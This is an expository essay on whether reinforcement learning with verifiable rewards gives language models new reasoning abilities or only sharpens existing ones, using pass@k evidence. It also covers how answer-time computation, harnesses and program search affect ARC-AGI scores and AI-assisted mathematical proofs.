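1. At large $k$, pass@k shows which problems a model is able to solve at all.
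2. Trained models do better at small $k$, but base models catch up and overtake them as $k$ grows.
3. Nearly every problem that the trained model solves is one the base model also solves.
4. The trained model's solutions already have a high probability under the base model.
5. So this training makes existing solutions more frequent and adds no new reasoning.

The evidence for the reversal is broad. It covers Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on six mathematics benchmarks, as well as tests of coding and of reasoning about images. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. Longer training widened the gap, as these scores for a 7-billion-parameter model on problems held out from training show:

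| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The reversal isn't quite universal, though. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same problems, three produced models that scored 0.1 to 0.6 points higher than the base model at pass@256.

The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a listed sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

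The fourth premise has much weaker support. Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on 16 solutions from each model to just two problems. Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can also hide an unlikely step that the solution depends on. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a key token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never write that token.

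They also tested distillation, which is training on solutions written by a stronger model. A version of Qwen that learned from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every $k$. This shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in what a model can solve. But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so it is still unclear where its methods came from.

### Ability or luck?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of 64%, so a high score at large $k$ doesn't by itself show any ability.

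Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model had guessed its correct answers by reading the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems, those a model got right less than 5% of the time. On a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On AIME, after they removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, 5 of 6 clear cases had a valid solution. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

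However, whether a solution counts as valid is a judgement call. One of the base model's solutions that the paper presents as correct, for a problem about the residents of "Aimeville", reaches the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 for a sum that should be 905. The method is sound, so the answer isn't a pure guess, but the reasoning isn't reliable.

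The more serious difficulty is with the first premise. With enough attempts, a model will produce any solution that has a nonzero probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would succeed with an astronomically large $k$. "Able to solve" therefore depends on a cut-off such as 256, and problems near the cut-off can cross it by chance. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.2%, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts and being counted as able to solve it.

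A model can also learn to solve new problems while its pass@256 falls, because the change in pass@256 is gains minus losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model began solving some problems early on that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

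Chen and colleagues argue that most updates can't raise pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, so its pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem only concentrates probability on the solutions the model already tends to produce. When they trained only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without normalising, so training could still make those answers less likely even when all eight were wrong. A refined version of the method matched or beat the base model at pass@256 on four benchmarks. The gain was 10 points on AIME 2025, or three more problems out of 30, but at most 0.4 points on the other three.

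### From zero to nearly every puzzle

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning does more than repeat existing skills, in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape, into a small programming language that no model had seen. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one at the end, and send the robot down different paths. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject all others.

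Qwen3-4B scored 0% at pass@128 on 100 test puzzles, which means at least 12,800 failures in a row. Ordinary training got nowhere, because every reward was zero. So the researchers trained in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, they gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%.
2. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. For another 450 steps or so almost nothing happened, and then accuracy shot up to nearly 100%.

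This is hard to describe as making an existing solution more frequent, but it may still be a new combination of known operations, because the prompt explains every instruction in the language. The recipe also doesn't always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the same partial credit never produced a correct program.

Sun and colleagues tested how far such learning transfers with a second task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained the model on six separate skills, such as handling a moving box or gravity. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills it had only practised individually, up from almost none before training. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a new kind of solution, such as those where the starting conditions make the motion repeat exactly.

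### Component skills come first

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked what a model must know before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine that knowledge. They invented thousands of biographies and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions about them. Some questions required facts stored in the weights, others required facts given in the prompt, and the target task required both. For example, the model might have to identify the business partner of a magazine's chief editor, with the editor named in the prompt and the partner's identity stored in the weights.

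They first used supervised training, in which the model imitates worked answers. The table gives accuracy on the target task before any reinforcement learning:

| Supervised training on | Familiar chains of relations | New chains | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| The combined task | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled accuracy on all three kinds of question for the model that had learned the skills separately. Models that had learned only one skill improved much less. Models given a little supervised training on the combined task, enough to start at a similar accuracy, gained almost nothing.

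The pass@k curves showed the same pattern. The advantage from reinforcement learning persisted up to $k=512$ when the model had both skills, but vanished by $k=32$ when supervised training had covered the combined task directly, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. This is good evidence that the outcome depends on the starting model, although the largest model in the study had only 3 billion parameters.

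### When better steps become a new ability

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how training could look like mere sharpening and still produce a new ability. If a problem has $M$ steps and step $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$, independently of the others, the chance of getting everything right is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{M} p_j$$

If each step succeeds independently 30% of the time, a model solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Raising the success rate per step to 70% gives 0.7⁵, or 17%. On a ten-step problem, a model at 30% would need about 117,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, while a model at 70% would need about 25. The base model eventually catches up in this calculation, but not within any number of attempts $k$ that researchers test.

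Wang and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations in four algebraic systems with unfamiliar notation, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. A base model had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of those problems had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate within that group was about 60%. The product of the accuracies on the individual steps predicted the final accuracy well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

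Whether this counts as new reasoning depends on which meaning of "recombining" is used. The models gained no new operation, since they could already do the steps some of the time. But solving a problem more than half the time is different in practice from failing it 128 times in a row. Those failures alone don't prove that the model couldn't solve the problem, because a model with a 0.24% success rate would fail 128 times in a row 73% of the time.

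The experiments' results are more consistent than their titles suggest. A model needs something to build on before correct answers can be rewarded, and partial credit, component skills or related puzzles can all provide it. The related puzzles must be similar in substance, though. Sun and colleagues' model mastered the sequence puzzles after practising on other pattern-matching puzzles, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers didn't help.

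Cai and colleagues used another starting point for reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they first gave 7- and 8-billion-parameter models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the models' limit. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. Another 38 cases went from solved to unsolved. If the changes were due to chance alone, these two counts would be about equal.

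This doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have done it alone, since the teacher may have supplied the crucial ideas. Some base scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek reasoning model got 15% on a standard mathematics benchmark with one attempt, while an older Qwen model got 50%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish in the expected format.

### Why other problems drop out

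Training can add solutions and lose others at the same time. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical account of the losses. The model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, and training changes the weight $w_j$ of strategy $j$ from its starting value $w_{0,j}$ according to its average success rate $f_j$:

$$w_j \propto w_{0,j}\,e^{\tau f_j}$$

where $\tau$ measures the amount of training. Suppose one strategy solves 90% of problems, another solves only the remaining 10%, and the model starts by choosing each half the time.

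| Amount of training ($\tau$) | Weight of the rarer strategy | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 88.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 90.0% | 90.8% |

The second half of training adds little to pass@1 but causes nearly all of the drop in pass@256, which resembles what Chen and colleagues observed. Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problem that no other strategy solves, any gain in pass@1 must reduce the success rate on at least one problem. If the strategies overlap enough, pass@1 can improve without such a loss.

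Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen a model's range, but the theorem behind this conclusion assumes that the model's strategies and their success rates stay fixed. It doesn't apply to a model that gets better at carrying out a strategy, as Wang and colleagues' models did. The theorem explains how a model can lose abilities, but it can't rule out the model gaining new ones.

According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), losses should also be worst on problems the base model solves only occasionally. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight attempts in a set will fail 85% of the time, so the model may settle on another approach before the right one is ever rewarded.

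### Larger models and agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might teach models more if they could interact with an environment over several turns instead of submitting one answer. Several 2026 studies tested this idea or looked at other settings.

*KARL* (2026) trained agents that search for information, starting from GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model than those in most of these experiments. After three rounds of training, the best of two attempts scored higher than the base model's best of sixteen. The paper presents this as evidence that training went beyond sharpening, but it isn't enough to show that. In the invented example above, the trained model's two attempts (76%) also beat the base model's sixteen (28%), yet the base model still scores higher when both models get enough attempts.

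*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, on one category of questions, the trained agent was slightly worse on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but moved ahead at around four attempts and led by 4 points at 64 attempts. Sharpening alone would normally produce a lead that shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The lead is small, however, and covers only one kind of question.

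Factual recall fits the sharpening account better. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models' advantage on trivia questions narrowed steadily as $k$ increased to 256, which makes sense if a reward can help a model recall facts it partly remembers but can't supply facts it never learned. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning to base models before they finished pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on arithmetic word problems, though 32 attempts may be too few for a reversal to appear.

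There is therefore much less evidence on large models than on small ones, and none of these studies shows a limit to what longer training of a frontier model could achieve. A stronger test would use tasks whose component skills researchers can check separately, as Cheng and colleagues did, and track a large model's results on each problem over hundreds of attempts.

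## What extra computation at answer time adds to rule finding

Reinforcement learning changes a model before it is given a problem, but a model can also do more work while answering, for instance by writing out intermediate steps or testing its guesses. This work can find rules that a quick answer would miss and eliminate rules that don't fit the examples. If the examples are fixed, though, it can't produce new evidence, so more than one rule may still fit.

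Here is a small grid puzzle, with dots for empty cells and letters for red, blue and green ones:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
R . .    . . .     . B G    . . .     . R .    ? ? ?
. . . -> . . .     . . . -> . . .     B . . -> ? ? ?
. . .    R . .     . . .    . B G     . . .    ? ? ?
```

At least two rules fit both examples. Every coloured cell may fall to the bottom of its column, or the whole grid may flip upside down. On the test grid, falling puts blue and red next to each other in the bottom row, while flipping leaves blue in the middle row.

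### Four ways to spend the extra computation

The simplest way to add computation at answer time is to let the model write before it answers. In a grid puzzle, it might write that red moved from the top row to the bottom row, guess that cells fall, check this guess against the second example and then apply it. Writing gives the model more sequential steps, but only the model checks them, and it may never try a second rule.

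A model can instead write each guess as a program, which a computer then runs on the examples:

```python
def fall(grid):                      # 0 is an empty cell
    columns = [sorted(c, key=bool) for c in zip(*grid)]
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]

def flip(grid):
    return grid[::-1]
```

A program that moved every cell down one row would fail, but both of these pass. A solver that prefers short programs would choose `flip`, which is much shorter, and would get the puzzle wrong if the designer meant the objects to fall.

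Test-time training briefly updates a model's weights on the examples in the problem it has to solve. Two examples are very few to train on, so the software makes altered copies, such as by mirroring every grid or swapping red and green. *LoopSight* (2026) describes a protocol that updates all of a model's weights in two separate runs. Each resulting model answers ten altered versions of the test grid, and the software reverses the alterations in the answers. This gives 20 answers, and the test grid counts as solved if either of the two most common ones is right. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that generates about 180 candidate answers per puzzle and ranks them with a score based on symmetry.

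In the puzzle above, mirrored copies would rule out "red goes to the bottom left corner", because red goes to the bottom right in a mirrored copy. This helps only if left and right don't matter in the puzzle, which the designers assume. Mirroring and recolouring can't distinguish falling from flipping, since both rules fit every copy.

An agent is a model that works in many steps, using software tools and reading the results. It could record in a file that "one row down" failed and that falling and flipping both fit, so a second attempt wouldn't start from nothing. It could then submit both answers to this puzzle. If the same rule governed an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent might be able to put a coloured cell in the middle row and watch what happens, which would show whether the rule is falling or flipping.

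### Rules that fit every example and are still wrong

Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of the program method in *Hypothesis Search*. They had GPT-4 propose rules in plain English, translate them into Python and revise the programs that failed on the examples. GPT-4 solved 30 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles this way, compared with 17 when it answered directly.

Checking programs against the examples doesn't settle which rule is right, because several rules can fit. *The Price of an Explanation* (Edgar A., 2026) compared programs with direct answers on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Direct answers solved 28 that no program-writing method solved. In 27 of those, at least one method had found a program that reproduced every example but gave the wrong answer on the test. So the main difficulty on these puzzles was choosing among the rules that fit, rather than finding one. A direct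 answer may draw on a learned sense of what puzzle designers usually intend, which a check against the examples can't supply.

Searching longer still helped overall. An evolutionary search that started from a single program written by the model solved about 10 more puzzles than the original programs did, without calling the model again. Programs also let the system stop searching once one fits every example, which saved up to 49% of the budget. A system that relies on direct answers has no such stopping point because it has no program to check against the examples.

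### Written reasoning beyond the training data

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known sceptical study of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers trained tiny transformers from scratch, with four layers and vectors of length 32, to control exactly what the models had seen. The models applied two operations to short strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the letter a fixed distance away in the alphabet, and the other moved every letter some number of places along the string. The models wrote out the intermediate result before the answer.

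The models were nearly perfect on the kinds of problems they had trained on, but got almost no full solutions right when a test combined the operations in a new way. Changes in string length or prompt wording also reduced their performance. A little further training on the new cases fixed the problem. The researchers saw this as a patch rather than evidence of reasoning, and concluded that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data.

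Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, replied in 2025 that such small models may be unable to reason at all, and that the task involved no alternatives to weigh. The objection about size is fair, but it doesn't show that large models do better on unfamiliar problems, because outsiders rarely know what a large model was trained on.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more informative answer in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They also trained small transformers from scratch, here with six layers, but varied how much of its own working each model could read. The models evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. An ordinary chain-of-thought model reads everything written so far, while a recursive model opens a fresh context for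 each subproblem, such as square(4), and passes back only the answer.

The paper explains the difference by description length:

1. Give every possible rule a length in bits. An idealised learner picks the shortest rule that fits its training data.
2. Let the correct rule have length $K$, and let the learner see $n$ examples. With probability $1-\delta$, its error rate on new cases from the same source is at most

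$$\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

3. A model that reads everything can imitate the recursive one by ignoring irrelevant text. This multiplies the length of the rule by at most a constant, apart from a small fixed cost.
4. The extra text also makes new rules possible, such as "copy the value that an earlier step returned". If such a shortcut fits the training data and is shorter than the correct rule, the learner prefers it.
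5. Suppose the shortcut is shorter than every fitting rule that uses only the subproblem. Then it must fail on some subproblem shown alone. If it never failed, it would itself be a rule that works from the subproblem, so it couldn't be shorter than all of them.

With a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the error rate in the second step is 0.7%. Tripling the rule's length raises the bound to only 2.1%, so reading everything adds little error on familiar kinds of cases. The bound does not apply when the kinds of cases change.

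The experiments followed this pattern. Training included only expressions whose full working took up to 595 tokens:

| Length of working, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 99.6–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, a random guess would be right about 10% of the time. Yang and colleagues also planted six shortcuts that worked in training but not in the test. The chain-of-thought models gave the answer predicted by the shortcut on 70–99% of test cases, depending on the shortcut.

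This is good evidence that a small model can fail on new cases because of what is in its input, even when the architecture and the underlying computation are the same. It is weaker evidence for the description-length explanation. The models clearly used the shortcuts, but perhaps because shortcuts need fewer sequential steps, as the earlier ALTA experiments would suggest. The designers also helped the recursive models by adding special markers to the data to show where each subproblem began and ended. Grid puzzles have no such markers, and the guarantee doesn't extend to subproblems the model has never seen.

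### The ARC-AGI record up to December 2026

The first large gain on ARC-AGI from long written reasoning came in December 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, according to a statement by the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, reproduced in Willison (2024). With 172 times as much computation, o3 reached 87.5%, a gain of about 1.6 points for each doubling. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning at answer time, because OpenAI had also trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles.

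ARC Prize's yearly competition limits entries to about $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. In 2025, the top score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03%, from an NVIDIA team that had fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. The winning score came from hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes, so the system couldn't have memorised their answers.

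The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) argued that frontier models could still reason only in areas their knowledge covered. The later scores don't refute this, because ARC puzzles deliberately use only basic concepts, such as movement and counting, and those in ARC-AGI-2 usually combine two or more rules. A high score therefore shows that a system can combine familiar ideas in new ways. This is much more than repeating a stored solution, but the system may still be limited to ideas it already knows.

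ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency as well as success. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than a human baseline for first-time players. The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

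| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is large at every level. With the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost, because the model needed fewer actions. With the adapter, more reasoning barely changed the score. Much of the extra reasoning under the standard harness may therefore have gone into repeating work the model had already done.

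Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%.

### Model, harness or designers?

Constantin (2026) overstates the harness's role in the title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported a similar change for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old context instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. Those games aren't the ones in ARC Prize's table, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but better memory evidently didn't take the older model anywhere near 99%.

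The model and the harness also don't contribute separate shares that add up to the score. Preserved reasoning is worth little if the model has inferred nothing useful, and a good inference is worth little if the harness deletes it. It is more useful to look at what information the harness provides. The adapter contains no rules of any game. It returns the model's own earlier conclusions, so the credit for inferring the rules belongs to the model. (This doesn't contradict the finding that recursive models do better by reading less. Earlier thoughts about the same game are relevant, while the working for a different subproblem mostly isn't.)

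Other harnesses prescribe a method. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that has a model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against everything observed so far and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99% without changing any weights. It used the second model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which inflates the score somewhat. NVIDIA (2026) similarly reported 100% for Claude Opus 5 inside its own agent system, compared with 30% for the model alone. These harnesses supply a way of investigating, but the model still has to discover each game's rules.

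Some designers also add a preference for simplicity by hand. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that models a game as a program and rewrites the program to use simpler abstractions, as a practical substitute for a bias towards short descriptions. A strong model may do some of this unprompted. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models and invented its own shorthand to track them.

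Designers contribute the most to AlexNot, which uses no neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built it to search for programs that compress the examples well, meaning short programs that make few errors. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide an evolutionary search, and the system keeps a distribution of answers instead of one. On the puzzle above, a system like this could keep both falling and flipping, weighted by fit and simplicity, if its language can express them.

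AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (16 of 120), using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. This shows that explicit search with a preference for simplicity can solve some of these puzzles, but the score is far below 91.25%, and people chose the concepts that make up the programs. An ensemble of AlexNot and NVIDIA's 2025 winner scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, compared with 24.03% for the winner alone, so the two seem to solve partly different puzzles.

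The best 2026 entries combined many parts. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, both on the public leaderboards. On ARC-AGI-2, independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a refiner inspects and revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, agents try short batches of actions and record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. The system does not train any weights on the test games, so it learns about each game only through the prompt and the files.

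Much of the remaining work went into fitting a model with 176 billion parameters onto small machines by removing parts of it and storing the rest in three bits per number. Frieder concludes that the scores came from many complementary choices rather than any single component. That is plausible, but we can't tell from it how many points each choice added.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports figures of that kind for the same open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and for others. Trimming the model's experts, which are interchangeable blocks that each handle part of the input, usually lowered the score by 2 or 3 points, but one trimmed version lost 17.8 points when it ran as an agent. Giving NVIDIA's 2025 model the first 4.5 hours and a newer model the rest scored 40.28, while the newer model alone scored 44.03. An agent that could run code three times per attempt solved 5 of 20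 test inputs, while direct answers solved 7 in one run and 4 in another. Twenty inputs are too few to show that tools don't help, but the result is a reason not to assume that they always do.

Not all of the credit can go to large language models. Faisal reports that one entry, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, above the previous year's winning score but far below the systems built on large pretrained models.

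### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics are a better test of whether models only repeat what they have read, because nobody had published a solution. Faisal mentions two such results: OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow under an outside force, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, working with Claude. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks.

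These results rule out the retrieval of a known solution. They don't rule out recombination, and it is hard to say what proof would. Each step of a computer-checked proof follows fixed rules, so at that level every proof recombines known operations, including those by human mathematicians. The objection that AI systems only recombine is meaningful only at a higher level, where a critic might say that they combine known methods but don't invent new ones.

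The proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes a statement about infinitely many cases, which checking individual cases could not do. It therefore doesn't fit one version of that criticism, that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which a long enough search can sometimes turn up without much insight. A proof can still be a clever combination of existing techniques, and deciding whether its method is new would take a close reading.

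Mathematics also suits heavy computation at answer time unusually well, because thousands of failed attempts do no harm when a program can verify the final proof. Inductive problems have no equivalent check. The examples can refute a rule, but a rule that fits them can still be wrong, as the 27 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles showed. The mathematical results are therefore stronger evidence about search and deduction than about choosing well among rules that fit the examples.

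ARC Prize's organisers make a similar distinction. According to Faisal, they say frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, but they see an "invention gap" in tasks that need new ideas. They are designing ARC-AGI-4 to test for that gap and aim to launch it in the first quarter of 2027.
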